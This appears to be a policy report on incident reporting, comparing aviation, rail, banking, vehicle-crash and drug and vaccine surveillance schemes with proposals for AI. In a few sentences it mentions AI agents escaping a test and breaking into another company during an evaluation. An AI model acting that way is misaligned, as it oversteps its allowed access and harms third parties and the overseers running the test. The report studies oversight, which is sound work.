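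Fines probably explain little of the effect. Romanosky, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*, lists maximum civil penalties from $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas to $500,000 in Florida, although many states set no maximum. With R at $10 million, Florida's maximum would induce reporting only if the chance of detection were above 95 per cent, and Arizona's only if it were above 99.9 per cent. Companies in those states still report breaches, so reputation, lawsuits or a habit of obeying the law must explain much of the reporting.

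### Why pilots report and railroads don't

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the confidential scheme that NASA runs for pilots and others in aviation, encourages reporting by placing little burden on reporters and rewarding them.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details. They then remove everything that identifies the pilot from the report and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.

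With some exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot can show that they filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the mistake was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

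Filing is therefore a kind of insurance. If a report takes $50 worth of a pilot's time and a suspension would cost $10,000, filing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the FAA would find out anyway is above 0.5 per cent. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA for involving the industry early in the design, and NASA for regularly telling reporters about the hazards it finds.

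The Federal Railroad Administration copied the scheme and hired NASA to run its own version, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). By 2022 only 23 of about 800 US railroads, less than 3 per cent, had joined. Wei and Heim attribute this to a lack of industry support, and note that some railroads left because they thought C3RS was ineffective.

Part of the explanation may be that a pilot can use ASRS without an airline's agreement, whereas a railroad worker gets protection under C3RS only if the railroad has signed up. By signing, the railroad gives up some of its power to discipline staff, so it bears most of the burden of a program that mainly benefits workers. A few railroads have joined since 2022, including at least one large freight company on a trial basis, so the count is probably out of date.

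Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS is a good model for AI, for several reasons:

- Competition between AI developers discourages them from sharing information, and they have been reluctant to reveal how they build their models.
- Harm from general-purpose AI crosses many industries and involves many more parties than a flight does.
- The FAA runs some of its other voluntary schemes together with labour unions, and AI companies have almost none.
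- The FAA works closely with airlines, and the same closeness with AI developers could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

The argument about competition looks a little weaker after 2026, when rival developers disclosed embarrassing incidents within weeks of one another. Keeping reports anonymous may be a harder problem. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot's identity because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a report of an agent escaping a particular kind of test could identify the company, and perhaps the team, without naming anyone. Wei and Heim note that fear of identification persists even in anonymous systems.

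An AI version of ASRS would not need companies' support the way C3RS did if legislators let individual employees file reports without their employer's permission and barred retaliation.

### Too many reports

The same formula can also predict over-reporting. US banks must report transactions that look suspicious, and the law protects them from being sued by the customer, who isn't told about the report. R is therefore little more than staff time, while the fine for missing a money launderer can be enormous. If a report costs $100 and a missed one costs $1 million, the bank should report any transaction with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it into trouble, even though nearly every report close to that threshold is useless.

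The economist Előd Takáts formalised this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, a bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and investigators use its reports to decide where to look. As the fine for missing a launderer rises, the bank reports transactions it finds less suspicious. Investigators can then no longer tell which transactions the bank seriously suspects, so they can learn less even though they receive more reports.

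Suppose a bank reports its ten most suspicious customers, and five of them are money launderers. Investigators with time for 20 cases look at all ten and catch all five. After the fine for failing to report rises, the bank reports 1,000 customers, of whom six are launderers. If the reports all look alike, investigators who pick 20 at random catch 0.12 launderers on average. Reporting is more complete, but the average number caught falls by 98 per cent.

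Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to hold back the weak ones. A fee would be a bad idea for AI developers today, since nobody has evidence that they report too much. But if a regulator made filing automatic and free while threatening fines of 3 per cent of turnover, developers would be closer to the banks' position, and their safest course would be to forward every alert their automated filters raise.

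Requiring more people to report can have a similar effect. Most US states require only certain professionals to report suspected child abuse, but some require every adult to. Grace Ho, Deborah Gross and Amie Bettencourt compared the two groups of states in 2017 and found that investigators were less likely to confirm a report of physical abuse where the duty was universal. States differ in many other ways, including how they define abuse, so the comparison can't prove that the law was responsible. But the result is what one would expect when untrained people face a penalty for not reporting.

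Kesari's one bad result, that complaints rose where companies had to disclose even low-risk breaches, also suggests that over-reporting can do harm. Perhaps people who get a letter about every trivial breach stop reading the letters. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the agency with poor reports.

### Agencies that would rather not know

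Wei and Heim point out that a regulator may have a reason not to ask for reports that could make it look bad. Each report of harm threatens the reputation of an agency that has approved the product or told the public that it is safe. Once a report is on file, critics can also ask why nobody acted on it.

A small agency may have the strongest incentive to limit the reports it receives. Gailmard and colleagues report that the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget was $10 million, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Officials who know they can't investigate the reports they receive may prefer a high reporting threshold and a web form that is hard to find, even if nobody decides to suppress anything.

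It helps if incident reports go to a body that does not regulate the industry. Neither NASA nor the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, can make rules for airlines. Wei and Heim think such bodies are better protected from political pressure and that companies trust them more. But these bodies can't order anyone to fix the problems reported to them.

### The dispute over safe harbours for AI companies

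GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that regulators protect developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes a bond for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay in before joining and get the money back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A $20 million bond would work like a $20 million fine, without the need to win a lawsuit first.

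Supporters can point to ASRS, and to a survey cited by Wei and Heim in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. The physicians may not have acted as they said they would. Wei and Heim also observe that a single system can rarely be used both to punish people and to learn from incidents, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it.

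Opponents of a safe harbour worry that a developer could escape liability by promptly reporting an incident to the government, leaving people injured by its AI system with no right to compensation. The developer might also take less care. Say a precaution costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a serious incident by 30 percentage points. If the incident would cost the developer $10 million, the precaution saves $3 million on average and is worth taking. If a safe harbour cuts that cost to $1 million, the precaution saves only $300,000, so the developer skips it and serious incidents become more likely, even though the regulator gets more honest reports of them.

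Regulatory capture is the other worry. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, found that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The legislature's own list of changes includes one that restricted some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An industry with that much influence over the duty to report would probably influence the exemptions too. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar objection to the federal framework, under which a government centre would develop tests for dangerous capabilities together with the companies it is testing. However, companies do not always push for weaker rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face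 break-in.

Specifying what the protection covers resolves much of the disagreement. ASRS waives a pilot's penalty for an honest mistake, but it excludes accidents and crimes, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing. An AI safe harbour could likewise waive the regulator's fines and keep the report out of court, while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence. The argument for protection is strongest for near misses, because there is no victim who could lose a claim. Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

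A narrow safe harbour would also have less effect. Suppose it lowers an honest reporter's cost from $10 million to $7 million, because the company still has to compensate its victims. With a $1 million fine for silence, reporting has the lower expected cost once the chance of discovery is above 7 ÷ 11, or 64 per cent. With a $30 million fine and no safe harbour, that threshold is 25 per cent, and with both it is 7 ÷ 40, or about 18 per cent. On these numbers, the larger fine lowers the threshold more than the safe harbour does, and it does not require anyone to give up a claim.

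Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside researchers who test companies' models, and clear protection for whistleblowers. Both would make discovery more likely without excusing the developer from anything.

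## Data quality: what a pile of reports can and cannot show

Even if every AI developer promptly and honestly reported every incident it recognised, a regulator could not tell from the number of reports alone which system was more dangerous. A chatbot with 40 reports might have ten times as many users as one with 10.

Three things determine how many reports arrive:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × completeness

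*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both warn that a raw count of reports mixes together how much people use a system, how risky each use is, and what share of harmful cases is reported. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in a million causes serious harm, and 10 per cent of those cases reach the regulator, which therefore receives 10 reports. In the second year people have 400 million conversations, but the developer has halved the risk, so the regulator receives 20. In the third year use and risk stay the same, but a newspaper investigation doubles the share of cases reported, and the regulator receives 40. Reports have quadrupled, although each conversation is half as risky as it was in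 the first year.

To turn a count of reports into a rate, regulators must divide it by the amount of use. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of this denominator among the unsolved problems of adverse event reporting for AI. They want regulators to see how widely companies deploy a model and how often people enter particular kinds of prompt. The second figure matters because asking a chatbot for recipes carries a different risk from asking it about mixing medicines.

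### Duplicates, gaps and moving definitions

One event can produce many entries in a database. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many covered the same cases or were general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. After removing these, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

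The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem, because one entry could cover thousands of people. The researchers used a language model to read the entries, and it estimated that 12 matching entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Analysts have to decide whether to count articles, events or people before they can interpret a trend.

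Other reports are hard to use because they omit information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports in the FDA's device database about products that use AI or machine learning. Of the four important fields it checked, some were much more complete than others. It counted blanks and "No information" as missing but "Not applicable" as complete, so the share of fields that would help an investigator is probably lower than the share it counted as complete.

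Even finding the reports about AI is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen reports by hand. They tried language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough. This may be one reason studies of AI devices use such different numbers of reports, although the studies also differ in which devices they include.

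*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events involving only 36 of the 691 devices studied: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may be safe or seldom used, or hospital staff may not have connected a patient's problem to the software.

The cause of a failure is even harder to establish. If a program that reads scans misses a tumour, the fault may lie with the model, the scanner, the hospital's settings or a radiologist who trusted the program too much. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 standard categories of device problem, but the software category covers ordinary programs as well as AI.

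The product may also have changed since the event. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. An update may have removed the reported fault or introduced a new one.

The EU's draft form for high-risk systems asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions with little guidance will produce uninformative answers unless someone investigates afterwards. They also found that the form doesn't define an incident's "end date", so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

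Definitions also change over time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme for sorting incidents by technology, if written before the current generation of language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the categories makes them useful again, but the new data can no longer be compared with earlier years.

### How mandated and voluntary reports differ

Some of these defects are worse when the law compels the report, and others when nobody does.

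| Defect | Mandated reporters | Voluntary reporters |
|---|---|---|
| No denominator | Often have usage figures, but may not have to send them | Cannot know them |
| Duplicates | Several companies may file on one event, and updates can look like new events | Many people may report the same event |
| Missing fields | Blanks in reports filed to meet a deadline | Little technical detail, such as the model version |
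| Uncertain cause | Cautious wording that admits as little as possible | Suspicion, and sometimes rumour |
| Changing definitions | Counts jump when the law changes | People apply their own definitions throughout |
| Publicity | Usually a smaller effect, because the duty applies anyway | Waves of reports after news coverage |

A company that could face a fine or a lawsuit has its lawyers review a report before filing it. They may put the same sentence in every filing, such as "the company is investigating and has not established a causal link", which is true but from which an analyst learns nothing. Gailmard and colleagues warn of "superficial compliance" when a mandate ignores the incentives of those who must report. Omissions can be worse than boilerplate, as when Cruise filed reports that left out the dragging of a pedestrian.

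Companies submit almost all the reports in the FDA's device database. Healthcare facilities send about 0.5 per cent and voluntary reporters about 0.7 per cent, according to figures cited in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. In Israel, medical institutions send between 3.3 and 8.6 per cent of reports. A nurse's report may lack the device's serial number, but it can describe what happened to the patient, which the manufacturer often learns only second-hand. An AI user's report can likewise describe consequences that are missing from the developer's logs.

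### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts who have no denominator can still compare the mix of reports about different products. Drug regulators often do this with the proportional reporting ratio. It divides the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm by the same share for all other products:

ratio = (reports of the harm for X ÷ all reports for X) ÷ (reports of the harm for others ÷ all reports for others)

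Suppose a regulator holds these reports about chatbots:

| | Self-harm reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 30 | 600 | 5% |
| All other systems | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 5 per cent ÷ 1 per cent, or 5. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to look more closely at any ratio of 2 or more that is based on at least three cases, so System X qualifies for a closer look. Chance is unlikely to explain the ratio, since its 95 per cent range is about 3.2 to 7.8.

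One advantage of the ratio over a plain count is that under-reporting cancels out if it affects all kinds of problem equally. If X's users report every kind of problem half as often as they should, the regulator has 15 self-harm reports among 300 instead of 30 among 600, but the share is still 5 per cent.

Publicity does not affect all reports equally. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about self-harm and System X, and 30 more people report cases they would not otherwise have reported. X now has 60 self-harm reports among 630, or 9.5 per cent, and the ratio rises to 9.5, with a 95 per cent range of about 6.6 to 13.7. The statistical evidence against X now looks stronger because of the newspaper story, although the risk has not changed.

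The ratio can also fall without any drop in harm. If X's customers also send 600 complaints about slow service, its self-harm share drops from 5 to 2.5 per cent and its ratio from 5 to 2.5. A developer could therefore make itself look safer by filing many trivial reports.

Now suppose the regulator learns that X has 100 million users and the other systems have 20 million combined. On the original counts, X has 0.3 self-harm reports per million users and the others have 2.5. X, which had looked five times worse than the others, now looks about eight times better. Even after the newspaper story, its rate is only 0.6 per million.

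The two results conflict because X's users send so few reports in total, 6 per million against 250 per million for the other systems. X may cause fewer problems of every sort, in which case the rate per user is the better guide. Or its users may have just as many problems but seldom report them, for example because X hides the reporting button. In that case, a problem with X is about 42 times less likely to be reported, and correcting for that would give X 12.5 self-harm reports per million users, five times the rate for the others. The proportional reporting ratio measures relative risk only if every system's users have other problems at the same rate.

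A regulator with these figures has good reason to read the 30 reports and question the developer, but no basis yet for telling the public that X is more dangerous or safer.

### Automated cars: mandatory reports without mileage

Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required incident reports for one kind of AI product under an order described on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout.

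Only companies that the agency names in the order have to report. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners and independent dealers have no duty. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets two deadlines:

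- **Five days** if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash in which a vehicle needs towing also counts.
- **The 15th of the following month** for less serious crashes that involve an automated driving system and damage property.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice". Under the order, a news article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not checked whether the claim is true. Companies therefore have little room to delay a report by calling the facts uncertain. As a result, the database also contains unverified allegations, and news coverage can trigger mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones.

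In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused because verification would delay the reports, and the agency wants them while the evidence is fresh. It can investigate crashes that concern it, and it compares company reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to find crashes that companies missed.

The current version of the order, which took effect on 16 June 2025, reduces clutter in the reports. Companies no longer file monthly reports to say that nothing happened. When two companies are responsible for the same car, only one has to report unless they have different information. A company also doesn't have to report a minor collision that causes $1,000 or less in damage if another vehicle hit its car.

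These changes probably made the data cleaner, but they also made it harder to compare crash counts over time. If reported crashes fell in the second half of 2025, the cause could be safer cars or the narrower rules. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the change in separate files. It cited the difficulty of comparing trends as one reason for leaving the 30-second rule unchanged.

NHTSA warns against ranking companies by their reports. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the assistance system was on. A company with better data may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are just as safe. Early reports are often incomplete, and companies must pass on new information they receive but don't have to look for more. Companies have also sometimes misclassified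 driver-assistance systems.

Some duplicates also remain, because although the agency gives reports of the same crash a shared number, the matching can fail when a company omits the vehicle's identification number or gets it wrong. Companies may also ask the agency to keep confidential three items that an outside researcher needs to find the cause of a crash: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the written account of the crash.

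Above all, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. When NHTSA was asked in 2026 to add mileage, it answered that the order is an early-warning tool and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, because one alarming crash can justify an investigation however many miles the fleet has driven. But it leaves everyone else unable to tell which system crashes more often.

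Published mileage lets readers convert crash counts into rates. If one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in 2 million, their rates are 2 and 5 crashes per million miles, so the company with four times as many crashes has the lower rate. The comparison is still rough because a mile through a city at night is harder to drive than a mile on an empty road at noon.

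### News counts checked against crash reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test automated vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, and the state publishes the mileage. Abraham and colleagues used the state's records to test whether news-based data could substitute for mandatory reports.

Abraham and colleagues took 75 automated-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, which had gathered 565 news reports about them, and borrowed a method from epidemic control. Health officials rarely have a full count of infections, so they judge which phase an outbreak has reached and act on that. The researchers define six phases for AI harms, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Their method is meant to adjust the count for late reports, amount of use and media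 attention before assigning a phase.

From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly number of incidents in the news-based database correlated only weakly with the number of collisions reported to California. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the two series share about 1.5 per cent of their variation. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which could be due to chance.

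The phases hardly matched either. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The news-based data showed "no evidenced occurrence" in 54 per cent of months, and the crash reports never did. (The paper counts 85 months in a period that contains 74, so its exact figures deserve some caution.)

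Some of the mismatch is expected, because journalists ignore scraped bumpers, which California requires companies to report. The test shows that news coverage is a poor guide to how often automated cars crash, but it does not show that journalists miss the serious crashes.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that incidents continued because of more driving rather than rising risk. They may be right, but the fall is not statistically significant. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27 per cent of the time.

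They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show how, they read the news-based incidents and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022, and its exit in 2023. They assume that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so risk mostly follows mileage. A safety regulator can't assume this, because its job is to check whether it's true. The exercise was also easier than a real judgement would be, since anyone who knows the industry already knew what had happened to Cruise.

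For deepfakes, nobody keeps a mandatory count or a record of use, so Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that eight face-swapping and similar tools had collected on the software site GitHub. With this adjustment, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023. The result held when they varied their statistical settings. But a star shows that a programmer liked a tool, and nobody knows how many fake videos correspond to each star.

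### Is harm growing faster than use?

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and use separately for two periods, then compare how fast harm and use have grown. They first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and the period covered. Their main example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

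No public source answers this directly, so the estimate combines several. Weekly US chatbot users rose from an estimated 34 million in January 2024 to an estimated 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of such conversations in which ChatGPT gave undesired responses, estimated from OpenAI's published tests, was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that.

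| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm grew, but use grew faster, so the average conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and use "escalating" for cases where harm per use rises while use grows or holds steady. When they ran simulations to allow for errors in the estimates, 58.6 per cent showed a mitigating pattern, 9.8 per cent showed an escalating one, and 31.6 per cent showed a trend too weak to classify.

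Although the estimates draw on several sources, the improvement depends mainly on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbot as well. The user numbers and the 0.15 per cent go into both of the first two rows, so they largely cancel out when one row is divided by the other. If OpenAI graded its newer models too generously, or if its competitors improved more slowly, the true improvement was smaller. Undesired responses are also not the same as injuries, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations ended in injury.

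Still, the estimate is far more informative than the incident databases. After cleaning, the OECD's monitor contained three individual cases for 2025. A regulator relying on it would not have known that chatbots might be mishandling millions of such conversations a year, or that the share they mishandled was probably falling.

### Does it happen, how often, and is it getting worse?

Reports are good at showing that a hazard exists, and one well-documented case can be enough. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents could break into another company while taking a test, however many other tests had run without a break-in. Several similar reports can also suggest a cause, which investigators can then look for in the logs.

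To estimate how common a hazard is, a regulator needs to know how much a system is used and roughly what share of incidents gets reported. *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16 per cent described actual harm and 4 per cent near misses. These are shares of reports, and nobody counted the patients whom the devices served without trouble, so the figures don't show what proportion of patients were harmed. Nor do they show that harm is four times as common as a near miss, because staff may report most injuries and hardly any near misses. The review says that such reports give no reliable estimate of how often harm occurs.

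It is sometimes easier to tell whether a hazard is getting worse. As with bird strikes, the number of reports per unit of use will show the trend if the share of incidents that get reported stays constant. That share changed for AI agents in 2026, when companies began searching their old records after the Hugging Face break-in.

No reporting system can adequately track some harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and companies' own usage data for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for people to report, such as what they tell a chatbot about suicide. Deliberate misuse is even harder to track. The researchers' method could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported.

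## Active monitoring: how an agency looks for harm itself

An agency can find out how often a product causes harm by looking at records of everyone who used it, including people who had no problems. The CDC began doing this for vaccines in 1990, when it set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with four health maintenance organisations (US insurers that also provide their members' medical care). In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a drug monitoring system with data on 100 million patients, and the FDA created Sentinel.

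Two late discoveries added to the pressure for speed: the bowel obstruction linked to the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, and the heart risk of the painkiller Vioxx. Davis (2013), who helped build the Datalink's weekly monitoring, describes both in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. Vioxx left the US market in 2004, although some researchers argue that its risk had been visible up to four years earlier.

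### How a query works

The FDA never holds most of the records that Sentinel searches. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes the process:

1. Insurers and healthcare organisations keep their own records and control who can see them.
2. Each organisation copies its records into a common format, so that a diagnosis or prescription looks the same everywhere, and removes or masks details that directly identify patients.
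3. A coordinating centre sends out a program that checks for missing or contradictory entries. Its staff then compare the new data with the previous batch.
4. When the FDA has a question, such as whether people on one drug have more strokes than similar people on another, the centre sends every organisation the same query.
5. Each organisation runs the query on its own computers and returns the results, which the centre combines.

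The organisations normally send only totals, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. The centre doesn't usually tell the FDA which organisation supplied which figures, and nobody may reuse data from one Sentinel project in another without each organisation's permission.

*Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* reports that Sentinel has 500.1 million patient identifiers and 1.3 billion person-years of records from 2000 to 2024. A person who changes insurer can have several identifiers, and the average identifier covers only 2.6 years. Sentinel should therefore be better at finding a stroke in the first month of treatment than a cancer that takes ten years to appear.

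The Datalink is smaller and faster than Sentinel. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists 13 member sites, 11 of which supply health records. The Datalink's analysts look for problems every week, whereas most of Sentinel's data partners update their records every 3 to 12 months, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023).

The weekly pace depends on collecting little data from each site. Davis reports that each site sends only five to ten variables, such as how many people were vaccinated that week and how many vaccinated people developed a particular condition, broken down by age and sex. Researchers always want more detail, and Davis warns that collecting it would slow the system until it stopped doing its main job.

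### Weekly tests and false alarms

The analysts need a baseline for the rate of an illness in vaccinated people. They can use the rate before the vaccine existed, or the rate in a similar group who did not receive it. They can also compare people with themselves, such as a baby in the first week after vaccination and the same baby in a later week. The baby's genes, family and doctor are then the same in both weeks.

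Checking the data every week makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless vaccine. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. In practice, each week's data include the data from earlier weeks, so the tests are not independent and the chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

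The Datalink deals with this through a rule called maxSPRT, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. Each week, analysts compare two explanations of the data: that the vaccine changes nothing, and that it raises the risk by whatever amount fits the data best. If they expected μ cases and saw a larger number, c, the usual form of the test for counts of rare events is

ratio = (c ÷ μ)ᶜ × e^(μ − c).

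If the analysts expected 4 cases and saw 10, the ratio is 2.5¹⁰ × e⁻⁶, so the data are about 24 times as likely if the vaccine multiplies the risk by 2.5 as they are if it has no effect. The analysts raise a signal when the ratio crosses a limit that they fixed in advance. They set the limit high enough that the ratio for a harmless vaccine has, say, only a 5 per cent chance of crossing it at any point in the planned period. Ten cases would look like strong evidence in a single test, but they might not be enough to cross the limit when the analysts test every week.

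An earlier version of the test checked for one particular increase in risk after vaccination. Davis's team used it to test the same data for a 20 per cent increase and for a doubling, and got opposite answers. Suppose researchers expect 100 cases and see 120. That count is about 6.5 times more likely if the risk rose by 20 per cent than if it had not changed. But it is about 20 million times more likely if the risk had not changed than if it had doubled, so a team that tested only for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine was safe.

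Datalink findings have both raised and eased safety concerns. Its data showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately, and the CDC changed its advice for young children's first dose. After VAERS reports showed a cluster of Guillain-Barré cases following a new meningitis vaccine, Datalink data showed no increase. Few people had been vaccinated by then, but the early figures reassured officials enough to let vaccination continue.

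### Rotavirus: the alarm and the measurement

The VAERS reports that led the CDC to suspend RotaShield in July 1999 showed no more cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, than chance would produce. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the notice that announced the suspension, estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by 1 June. Counting one week after each dose gives about 28,800 years of infant life. Intussusception normally affects 51 infants per 100,000 a year, so about 15 cases would be expected by chance in those weeks, compared with the 11 that VAERS had received.

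The CDC was worried because it knew that VAERS was incomplete. At the reporting rate given earlier for this condition, an estimated 47 per cent, 11 reports would mean about 23 cases. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants reported by July had fallen ill within a week of a dose. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given last week than one given last month.

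Medical records from the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Northern California showed that one of 9,802 vaccinated infants had developed the obstruction within a week of a dose. The estimated risk was 5.7 times normal, with a 95 per cent range from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, 5 of 18 affected infants had received the vaccine, all within the two weeks before they fell ill. The CDC called none of this evidence conclusive at that stage, but it acted because all three sources suggested that the vaccine increased the risk.

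Larger investigations then confirmed the link. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose, which meant one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Davis and other researchers later replayed the Datalink's old records as if they had arrived week by week, and their program found the link fairly easily, although the researchers already knew which vaccine and illness to look for.

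RotaTeq arrived in 2006 and Rotarix in 2008. Each vaccine's trial, in at least 60,000 infants, had shown no sign of intussusception, but *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* notes that the trials could not detect a risk below 1 in 10,000. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reviewed what researchers found once millions of infants had received the vaccines.

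| Vaccine | Where the estimate comes from | Extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | CDC's 1999 investigations | 10 to 20 |
| Rotarix | Vaccine Safety Datalink, 2008–2013 | 5.3 |
| RotaTeq, first dose | Insurance claims in PRISM, an FDA-sponsored programme | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| RotaTeq | Vaccine Safety Datalink, 2006–2013 | No clear increase |
| RotaTeq, first dose | VAERS, 2006–2012 | 0.7 |

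Passive reports again gave an early hint. By September 2007 VAERS had 160 reports of the obstruction after RotaTeq. The overall rate was no higher than normal, but the cases clustered in the first week, so reviewers advised further monitoring. The Datalink found no increase for RotaTeq in analyses up to 2008, 2010 and 2013. An extra risk of 1.5 per 100,000 adds only three cases among 200,000 infants, which are easy to miss. PRISM had records of 1.3 million RotaTeq doses and found an increase, though its estimate of the risk in the first week ranged from 2 to 39 times normal.

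VAERS was more useful here than its reputation suggests. Researchers compared reports from different periods after vaccination and estimated 0.7 extra cases, not far from PRISM's estimate. This method works only for harms that occur soon after exposure, and it depends on assumptions about how reporting changes over time.

Knowing the size of the risk helped officials decide to keep recommending the newer rotavirus vaccines. Yen and colleagues cite estimates that vaccinating US infants born in one year prevents about 53,000 rotavirus hospitalisations by age five and causes between 35 and 166 hospitalisations for bowel obstruction. Officials would have found their recommendation much harder to defend with only VAERS reports.

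### RADAR: fewer cases, fuller files

Insurance records show that a patient had a stroke but may contain little about the cause. Researchers began the Research on Adverse Drug events And Reports project (RADAR) in 1998 to collect such information. When they suspected a serious drug reaction, they sought out the patients' histories.

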